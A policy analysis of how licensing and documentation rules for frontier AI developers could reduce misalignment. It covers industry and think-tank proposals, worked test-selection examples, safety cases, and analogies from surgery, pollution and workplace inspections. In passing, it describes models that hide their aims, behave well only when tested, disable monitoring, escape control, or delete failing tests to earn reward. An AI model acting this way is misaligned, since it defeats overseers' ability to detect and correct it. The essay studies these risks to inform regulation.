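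Ball and Ramakrishnan propose whom the law should cover but do not say which requirements it should impose. The options they list range from disclosure to the operating licenses and continuous inspections of the nuclear industry. An option between these would require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Lawmakers could combine the proposal with any of the burdens of proof described here.

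### Leaving the government to find a fault

ARI, which complained that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, published its own proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The proposal would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and which results trigger safeguards. The federal government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could not later lower the public's safety margins.

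Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. If a market for accredited private examiners developed, they could take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge the framework itself. Few other designs separate these two tasks so clearly.

Under ARI's plan, a developer would not need permission to release a model. The developer's framework would have to include the conditions for stopping, and any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate would require the developer to halt further work or release until it was resolved. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such evidence would be hard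 to provide for a model that officials only suspected of hiding its aims.

AI companies have proposed federal rules of their own. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, would eventually require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for the release decision, publish the findings and explain how they responded.

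In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up, because the evaluator cannot block a release and the deadline favors the developer. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, one of the main risks the blueprint is supposed to address.

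Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that includes options for blocking unsafe models. An agency could fine a developer or bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. The agency could do this if the developer had not published the required reports, or if the independent evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or did not get enough time or access. It could also do so if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

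Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the law could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from a capricious official. But if government scientists suspected that a model was misaligned but the outside evaluator disagreed, the agency might have no grounds to stop it.

### What the designs require on misalignment

Most of the designs for frontier models mention misalignment, as the table shows, but usually treat it as one more thing to test for.

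| Design | Who has to prove what | Requirement aimed at misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developer shows that it met safety standards | Tests of controllability; possibly alignment techniques in training |
| Center for AI Policy | Developer shows its safeguards, security and risk analysis | Analysis of controllability and strategic deception |
| Mark and Scher | Developer makes a safety case before development | Release only of models that are aligned |
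| ControlAI | Developer submits plans and makes a safety case | Shutdown procedures; ban on systems that escape |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Developer shows that the system is fair, accurate and secure | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Left open | Left open |
| ARI | Developer justifies its framework; government must find a fault | Tests and thresholds for misalignment |
| OpenAI | Government evaluates the model but cannot block it | Developer evaluates misalignment and loss of control |
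| Anthropic | Government must find one of the listed violations | Developer and outside evaluator assess loss of control |

Anderljung and colleagues define controllability, which is close to alignment, as how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. They suggest measuring it by how users rate a model's answers, how often it makes things up and whether it refuses harmful requests. A model with hidden aims could do well on all these measures. They also want developers to test whether a model can deceive its evaluators, but acknowledge that this kind of failure is harder to detect.

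Anderljung and colleagues also suggest that future standards might require developers to use state-of-the-art alignment techniques during training, to guard against models that understand their situation and deceive people. Unlike a test, this could change what the model is disposed to do. The standards might also limit how far a developer could exceed the computing power used for the largest model known to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues call these practices "nascent", and requiring the best available technique will not help much if that technique doesn't work. The Center for AI Policy quoted OpenAI's view that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence."

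ARI is more specific about what should happen after a bad result. Each developer would have to explain how it tests for misalignment, why those tests are sufficient, and what behavior or score would require it to respond. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to postponing a release if the model tried to disable its monitoring during a test. Such a commitment comes close to a standard for the finished model, although it would work only if the tests caught the behavior.

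### Whether regulators could run a licensing system

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that the government could carry out licensing at all. According to Stanford HAI's summary of their work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for evaluating models before release. These would take months, if not years, to establish. At worst, licensing could make the public less safe by hindering useful safety research.

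Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress might not fund a central regulator. He gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, but Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly. Ball also expects a central regulator to attract lobbyists from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, for instance, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice from a model.

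Supporters of licensing have some good replies. Guha and colleagues have many of the same concerns about registration, disclosure and auditing, so they do not show that a milder system would work better. They also think the government can reduce the problem by designing rules with feasibility in mind. The regulator would also have few companies to supervise. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. ARI would have a dedicated team examine each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

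The objection about speed is harder to answer. Mark and Scher think approval regulation would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but they expect slow federal rulemaking to be its largest obstacle. New models could arrive before an agency had finished writing the rules for the old ones.

Limited regulatory capacity is the biggest problem for the proposals that require the most of developers. An agency with modest expertise can check whether a company kept an incident register, but to judge an argument that a model is aligned, it would need staff who understand the evidence about as well as the developer's researchers do. A government that starts with requirements its staff can check will therefore tend to choose those that reveal the least about the model.

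### The cost to smaller companies

Much of the cost of lawyers, auditors and secure computers is fixed, and a large company can spread it over far more revenue than a small one can. Licensing could therefore give the large companies it is meant to restrain an advantage over smaller competitors. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for such companies, acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the firms that hold licenses.

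The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposal would cover only companies with more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in research spending. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would equal 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget, which is unlikely to determine whether the company survives.

However, an exemption protects a start-up only until the company outgrows it. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a company reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the government could subsidize compliance for smaller organizations. That would help with the expense, but a new company could still lose months waiting for a decision while established rivals sold models already approved. The objection seems stronger against licenses that require approval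 for each release than against company-wide rules, which could let a company keep releasing models while examiners work.

### Private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes to let private organizations compete to do the regulator's job. A government commission would license these organizations. Each would write technical standards for safety and security, and audit its clients once a year. AI developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

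Developers might pick the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the immunity of all its clients at once. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the commission might hesitate to impose such a drastic penalty if most of the leading developers used the same certifier.

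ARI and Anthropic would limit the developer's choice of evaluator. Under the last stage of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Neither would give developers immunity in exchange for compliance.

Ball includes alignment research among the safeguards that a governance system should encourage, so a certifier could require it. But his proposal rewards developers for reducing misuse, and a certified developer would still be liable if its model escaped during internal use and defrauded people. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to prevent such an escape, but a certifier competing for clients would have little reason to add expensive alignment requirements.

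## How a requirement could make alignment more likely

A developer can meet most of the proposed license conditions by taking certain steps and keeping evidence that it took them. Those steps matter for alignment only if they change which models reach the public or how developers build them. A requirement could do this through selection, correction, learning or incentives.

### The four routes

Selection means that the regulator refuses misaligned models, so fewer reach the market. The licensed models are safer as a group than the ones developers submitted, though no individual model improves. Selection requires a regulator with the power to refuse models. S.5616 and the two Senate licensing frameworks would create that power, but S.2938 would not.

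Correction means that a developer finds a fault in its model and removes the cause. Suppose testers notice that a coding model sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The developer traces this to a grading program that rewarded the model in training whenever no test failed. The developer repairs the program so that it no longer rewards cheating, then retrains the model. If the developer had only trained the model not to delete tests, the model might have learned another way to earn the reward without fixing the bug.

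Learning is slower, and it benefits later models. Once other companies hear about the faulty grading program, they can check their own. This can work without any power to refuse a release, and even after the harm, as it does in aviation. But someone has to share the information, and a company may not want its rivals to have it.

A licensing requirement gives developers an incentive before they submit a model. A developer that expects the regulator to refuse to license a deceptive model has a reason to spend more on alignment research, or to give up a training method that improves performance but encourages cheating. But if making a model look aligned is easier than making it aligned, the threat of refusal encourages the developer to work on the model's appearance instead.

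The case for any requirement depends on four premises: misaligned models fail it more often than aligned ones; developers respond to a failure by doing more than hiding the symptom; they were not already planning to do the same work; and the requirement does not displace better work or give people false confidence.

### An illustrative example

Much depends on what happens after a test. Suppose, for example, that developers submit 100 models and that 20 of them are misaligned. A test flags 12 of the 20 misaligned models (60 percent) and mistakenly flags 8 of the 80 aligned ones (10 percent).

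If the regulator refuses every flagged model, it licenses the other 80. Of these, 8 are misaligned (20 − 12) and 72 are aligned (80 − 8). The misaligned share is 8 ÷ 80, or 10 percent, half the share among the models submitted. The refusals also keep 8 aligned models off the market.

Suppose instead that every developer can meet the requirement whatever its model is like, for instance by keeping a log of its tests. The regulator then licenses all 100 models, and 20 percent of them are misaligned, the same share as without a license. The share is also 20 percent if developers patch the flagged models until they pass, without changing their alignment. The public is then slightly worse off than before the test, because the 12 models that once showed warning signs no longer do.

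Finally, suppose developers truly repair half of the 12 misaligned models the test flagged, and the regulator then licenses all 100 models. Six models become aligned, which leaves 14 of the 100 misaligned.

| What happens after the test | Models licensed | Misaligned models among them | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator refuses flagged models | 80 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
| Every developer meets the requirement regardless | 100 | 20 | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
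| Developers patch flagged models without changing their alignment | 100 | 20 | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Developers repair half the flagged misaligned models | 100 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 14 ÷ 100 = 14% |

Repair can do better than refusal, but only if it usually works. Developers would have to repair 10 of the 12 to match the 10 percent that refusal achieves. If they repaired all 12, the figure would fall to 8 percent and no good model would be lost.

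### Whether misaligned models fail more often

An incident register looks the same whatever a model's aims are, so requiring one cannot directly identify misaligned models. It might do so indirectly if the companies that keep bad records also train misaligned models, which is plausible in an industry with hundreds of firms of varying quality. But there are only about five frontier developers, and all can afford good compliance staff, so a failure to keep the register would probably be rare and reveal little about the model.

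A test of the model's own behavior is more closely connected to the model's aims. But a misaligned model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave well during the test. If the test in the example flagged only 10 percent of misaligned models, the same rate as for aligned ones, the regulator would license 18 misaligned models out of 90, which is still 20 percent. If the test flagged no misaligned models, the figure would rise to 20 out of 92, or about 22 percent, because the regulator would be refusing only aligned models.

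Combining several weak tests can produce a strong one. Suppose the regulator adds a second test with the same error rates as the first and refuses any model that either test flags. Then 16 percent of misaligned models (0.4 × 0.4) and 81 percent of aligned ones (0.9 × 0.9) would pass both tests, and about 5 percent of licensed models would be misaligned. However, this assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A model that recognizes one test may well recognize a similar one, so the second test should be as different from the first as possible.

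### Repairing a model or training it to pass

Developers seldom want to throw away a model that has failed a test, because it is usually quicker to train the model further until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) explains why this can make the test worthless.

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, each with a 10 percent chance of working. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights can make the model pass without making it aligned.

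One option is to build the test into training and penalize the model whenever it fails. Training reduces the penalty through small adjustments to the weights, and the shortest path is probably a tiny change that hides the fault. MacDermott concludes that the finished model would still have about a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but acknowledges that this is an intuition and not a proof, since nobody can be sure what path the training would take.

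The developer could instead save the test for the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and trains a new one with another idea from the list. Out of 100 models trained this way, 10 would be aligned, and 9 of those would pass. The other 90 would be misaligned, and 9 of those would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 9 in 18 chance of being aligned, or 50 percent. The developer is five times as likely to end up with an aligned model this way as it would be if it trained against the same test.

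MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. The first one who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first passerby looks up the translation and takes the money, so Bob can't tell from the translation whether the winner speaks French.

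The method that works is expensive. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six, on average, for each one it could release. Few companies would willingly discard even one frontier model. Real developers also use the scores of earlier models to choose what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random. MacDermott accepts that this can gradually fit the models to the test, though far less than training on it directly.

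The odds could also be much worse than in the example. If only 1 percent of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2 percent. Commenters on the post added that the ideas on the list may succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or very hard. If none of the ideas works, repeated attempts are dangerous because a misaligned model may eventually pass. When each misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of a developer's first seven will pass is better than even. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

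Others think MacDermott draws the line between training and testing too sharply. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training already includes many rough measures of alignment, and that developers should train on some and hold others in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, argues that training against imperfect measures of good behavior can help produce it. It also argues that current models are already fairly well aligned in some important ways, and lists a study by the research group FAR that found, according to its title, that lie detectors "can either Induce Honesty or Evasion".

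These replies are persuasive about training in general, but they do not apply to a developer that patches its model against the licensing test. The regulator needs at least one measure that the developer has not trained on, or it will learn nothing from a pass. It could keep some of its tests secret and use different ones when a developer resubmits a model. It could also ask the developer to explain what caused the failure and to retrain from a point before the fault appeared. The explanation can be wrong, but a developer that has to give one will find it harder to fix only the symptom.

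### Work that developers would have done anyway

The leading developers already do much of what the proposals would require. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some have internal panels that deliberate on new systems, and at least 20 developers have published reports on their risk management under a voluntary framework from the G7 group of large economies. If every developer would run the test in the example and hold back flagged models even if no license required it, the license would change nothing. If only the developers of half the models would do so, 90 models would be released without a license requirement, and 14 of them, or about 16 percent, would be misaligned. The license would then lower the share of misaligned models by about 6 percentage points instead of 10.

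Improvements credited to a safety program may have come before it began. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes a voluntary program that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up with metal finishing companies in 1998. Around 300 companies joined and could show that they polluted less than in 1992. But Jason Scott Johnston, who studied the program, found that many of the improvements came before it started and that its effect was limited at best.

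A program may also have the least effect on the companies that most need to improve. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied plants that had promised the EPA that they would police themselves, and Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes their conclusions. On average, these plants later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this among plants with clean records, but no such evidence among plants with a history of violations.

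Still, a company can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. The broken commitments that ARI complained of suggest that a requirement could be worth having even if it only made developers keep doing what they already do.

### Displaced work and false confidence

Compliance takes time away from other work. At a conference that Coglianese and Nash summarize, one participant guessed that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year. At an AI company, the people best able to write about a model's alignment are the researchers who work on it, and any time they spend on a license application reduces their time for research.

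If the regulator in the worked example refuses flagged models, the loss of research would have to raise the misaligned share of submitted models from 20 to 36 percent to cancel the benefit. At 36 percent, the regulator would license 14.4 misaligned models and 57.6 aligned ones, so the misaligned share of licensed models would be back at 20 percent. An effective test can therefore be worthwhile even if it displaces a good deal of research. A requirement that every developer can meet has no such benefit, so any research it displaces is a net loss.

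False confidence is harder to measure. Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of plants that had promised to police themselves. This saves effort if the plants keep their promise, but it is a mistake if they change nothing. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft also gave people unwarranted confidence in its safety. Customers might likewise trust a licensed model too much. If licensing halved the chance that a model was misaligned, customers would cancel out the benefit by giving it twice as much unsupervised work as an unlicensed one.

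### Surgical checklists

Researchers have tested process requirements in fields where they could count the results. In surgery, for example, a checklist that worked well in a trial did much less when a government promoted it everywhere.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The surgical team stops before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, and confirms aloud that it has taken basic steps such as checking the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with complications fell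 from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

Staff also changed what they did. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Before the checklist, 34.2 percent of patients received all six, and afterward 56.7 percent did. Each hospital had a lot of help: a local project leader, information about where its own practice was deficient, training, and a visit from the main investigators. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement could have come from something else, such as the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching.

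In July 2010 Ontario's health ministry began to require hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives, but any reduction was far smaller than in the trial, where deaths halved. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was already below the rate the trial hospitals reached with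 it.

Under the policy, hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* excerpts an editorial in which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues also suspect that teams may not have followed the checklist properly. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed it for only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, but Urbach and colleagues warn that these patients probably differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, a team may not have time to complete the checklist in a desperate emergency.

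Results elsewhere are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6 percent in relative terms when hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a national safety program, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. No similar improvement occurred among patients who did not have surgery. The checklist seems to help most where hospitals also train their teams and want the program to work, and a government cannot easily require either.

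### Pollution-prevention plans

The research on pollution is more encouraging for process requirements. During the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and write plans for reducing the risk. The states did not tell the factories which technology to use or how far to cut pollution. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer use the title phrase for rules that make a company plan toward a public goal but let it choose its methods. A law requiring an AI developer to write its own safety framework would work much the same way.

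*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories that had to write plans with those that did not, using data on just over 31,000 factories. The factories with plans had larger reductions in toxic releases and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report on the research project that included Bennear's study, says the reductions were 30 percent larger than at other factories.

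The likely explanation is that managers had never looked for cheap improvements. A search takes time, and the expected savings may not seem worth it, but once the law requires the search, managers have good reason to adopt changes that save money and reduce pollution. The same could happen with AI. A developer that has to look for cheating during training might discover a faulty grading program and gladly fix it, because customers don't want a coding model that cheats either. Planning rules do less where safety is expensive. Many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that such rules alone could make companies invest heavily or change their business strategy, and some warned that companies might just "go through the motions".

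The size of the effect is also uncertain, partly because factories report their own releases. They have to report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount, so a factory can reduce its use to just below the threshold and disappear from the data while still releasing the chemical. Stavins and Miller estimate that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found a smaller effect from state pollution-prevention programs, a cut of 11 to 15 percent, and found that factories responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, describe the gains from flexible rules in general as "marginal and at times only potential".

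### Workplace inspections

The best-designed of these studies, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random, the results are unlikely to reflect a difference in how careful the employers already were.

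Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales or the companies' survival.

Employers in both groups had to follow the same safety rules, so the study measures the value of inspections, not of the rules. This favors licensing proposals that would send in examiners over those that would accept a developer's own report. Coglianese and Nash describe a similar finding by Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson, who attributed much of the improvement in water quality in Boston's Charles River to government enforcement. However, a safety inspector can see an unguarded saw and order the employer to cover it, while an inspector at an AI company could confirm that researchers ran a test but would have much more trouble seeing whether the model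 is dangerous.

### When nobody can count the outcome

One objection is that these researchers could count deaths, pounds of chemicals or injuries, but nobody can count misaligned models in the same way. A misaligned model may behave well for years, and when a model does cause harm, it may be unclear whether its aims were the cause.

The objection is serious. In Ontario, researchers discovered that the checklist had helped less than expected only because they had hospital data on deaths and complications. Without those data, the ministry would have had the 98 percent compliance figure and no reason to doubt that the checklist was working. An AI regulator could be in that position for a long time. It would know how many developers had run the required tests, but not what share of misaligned models the tests caught, because it would not know which models were misaligned.

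Measurement also helped the requirements work. The hospitals in the first checklist trial learned where their practice fell short, and factories could compare their progress with that of others in their industry. A developer that cannot measure alignment may follow its plan faithfully for years without learning that it has no effect.

The research on pollution partly answers this. Stavins and Miller conclude that planning rules are potentially most useful where regulators cannot easily measure a reduction in risk but can easily measure the effort put into planning. Alignment fits that description very well. But they add that planning must actually reduce the risk. There was good reason to think it would for toxic chemicals, since a factory that uses less of a chemical has less of it to spill. Nobody has established a similar connection between a developer's safety plan and the aims of its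 model.

Researchers can gather some evidence on a smaller scale. They can train a model to have a hidden fault, give it to a team that doesn't know what the fault is, and see whether the team's methods find it. Such trials give a detection rate like the 60 percent in the worked example, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose on its own. A regulator could use the trials to choose between requirements before imposing them, and could later check whether serious incidents became less common among licensed models. Neither the trials nor the later check would settle whether a particular model was aligned, but a requirement whose methods missed even planted faults would be a poor condition for a license.

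### What a record of diligence is good for

A requirement that does nothing for alignment may still produce a useful record of diligence, most obviously for use in court. If a model causes harm, dated records of what its developer tested and found, and who approved the release, could help a judge decide whether the developer was negligent. They could protect a careful developer from unfair blame, or show that a manager read a warning and released the model anyway.

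The record's importance depends on the liability rule. If developers are liable only for carelessness, good records can decide the case. Under the Center for AI Policy's stricter rule for very large harms, good records would not excuse developers, so they would have a stronger reason to care about results, but only if they expect to be around to pay damages.

Insurers could use the same records to decide whom to cover and how much to charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm and when it encourages carelessness because someone else will pay. Trout suggests that insurers could do a lot to reduce catastrophic accidents in frontier AI, where market pressure alone provides too little discipline, but only if the government intervened. A discount for developers with good records would not be enough if the records were unrelated to the risk.

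Records also help investigators after a failure. If a developer discovers that a released model has been deceiving users, it will want to know which training data or grading program was responsible and which of its other models were trained with it. With good records, the developer could find out within days and warn other companies.

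## Documentation, from registration to safety cases

Nearly every licensing proposal requires developers to submit documents, but some documents commit developers to much more than others. A registration form requires little more than accurate contact details, while a safety case requires the developer to defend the claim that its model is safe. A regulator could reject that claim even if the developer had followed every procedure.

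### Five kinds of document

Registration data identify the developer to the government. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, requires a large frontier developer to file its business names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact. A developer fails this requirement by filing nothing or filing something false, and the properties of its models have no bearing on whether it complies.

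A model card describes a single model, including its intended uses and often its test results. California accepts one as the transparency report that a developer must publish when it releases a frontier model. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires every frontier developer to give basic facts such as the release date and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A model card fails the requirement if it omits or misstates something, but not if it accurately reports that the model is dangerous.

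A risk-management plan lists the dangers of a project, the measures against each, and the people responsible. A developer can fail by overlooking a danger it should have known about or by not taking a measure it planned.

A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models. If a model reaches a threshold and the company does not respond as promised, the company has broken its framework. But the promise has to be definite, because a company that has promised to "consider" a pause can comply just by discussing one.

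In a safety case, the developer states a claim about a particular system, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. The case fails if any necessary step is wrong or unsupported. This makes it the only one of the five documents that can fail because of the model itself, even when the developer has done everything required.

### A safety case for alignment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that developers typically use in a safety case: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had those capabilities (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment).

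Suppose a developer wants to defend the claim "this model will not act against its developer's intentions." Only an alignment argument will do, because the other two leave open what the model would try. A short outline might look like this:

1. The developer has written down its intentions in enough detail for a reviewer to recognize a violation. The evidence is the written specification, with examples of hard cases.
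2. The model acts as intended in tests. The evidence is the full set of results, including failures.
3. The tests resemble the work that the model will do after release. The evidence is a comparison with records of how customers used earlier models.
4. The model acts the same way when it does not think that anyone is testing it. **The evidence runs out here.**
5. Later updates will not change this. The evidence is a commitment to repeat the tests after each update.

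A developer can gather some evidence for step 4 by making its tests more realistic, searching the model's internal workings for signs that it recognizes a test, and monitoring the model after release. But a model may recognize even a realistic test, and researchers may miss the signs that it did. Monitoring comes too late to support a decision made before release. Step 5 has the same problem, because repeating the tests helps only if they were informative the first time.

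The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined gave similarly little detail on how developers would make a safety case. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but did not explain how it would produce one, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches." The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

A developer could instead defend a more modest claim, such as that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. It could test this by having a team try to get harmful actions past the monitoring system. A regulator might reasonably grant a license based on these safeguards, but it would still know little about the model's aims. The developer would have to repeat the argument for each more capable model, because safeguards that contain one model may not contain the next.

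### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks but not safety cases. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework that covers, among other things, their capability thresholds, safeguards and protection of model weights. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

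| Law | Framework duty applies from | Maximum fine | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Every year from 2028 |

The laws cover misalignment better than S.5616 would. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York also require developers to address the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

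However, a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" these matters (California's wording), so it could set its thresholds very high and still comply. New York expressly allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks, which makes their promises more credible but also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California.

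Legislators in California and New York considered stronger rules. A California Assembly analysis says that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements developers made reasonably and in good faith. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

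Illinois kept the audit duty, and its bill passed by 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, assess the developer's internal controls, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law requires screening for conflicts of interest.

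An auditor could therefore catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run. But the audit measures compliance, so a developer that followed a weak framework would pass.

### What companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR's list of covered threats names misalignment or loss of control only for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI.

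Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young industry. The scores measure the companies' written frameworks, not their practices.

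A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent overall. It would score 75 percent on governance, which includes risk committees and internal audits, but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk. A license could presumably get companies to appoint risk officers fairly quickly, since banks and airlines have shown how, but lawmakers may have no mature practice to copy for risk analysis.

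Some of the promises also depended on what competitors did. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a release partly by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. If one company lowers its standards, others with such clauses can follow without breaking their frameworks.

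### How often companies loosened or broke their promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined 710 commitments across twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so loosening accounted for a little under half of all material changes.

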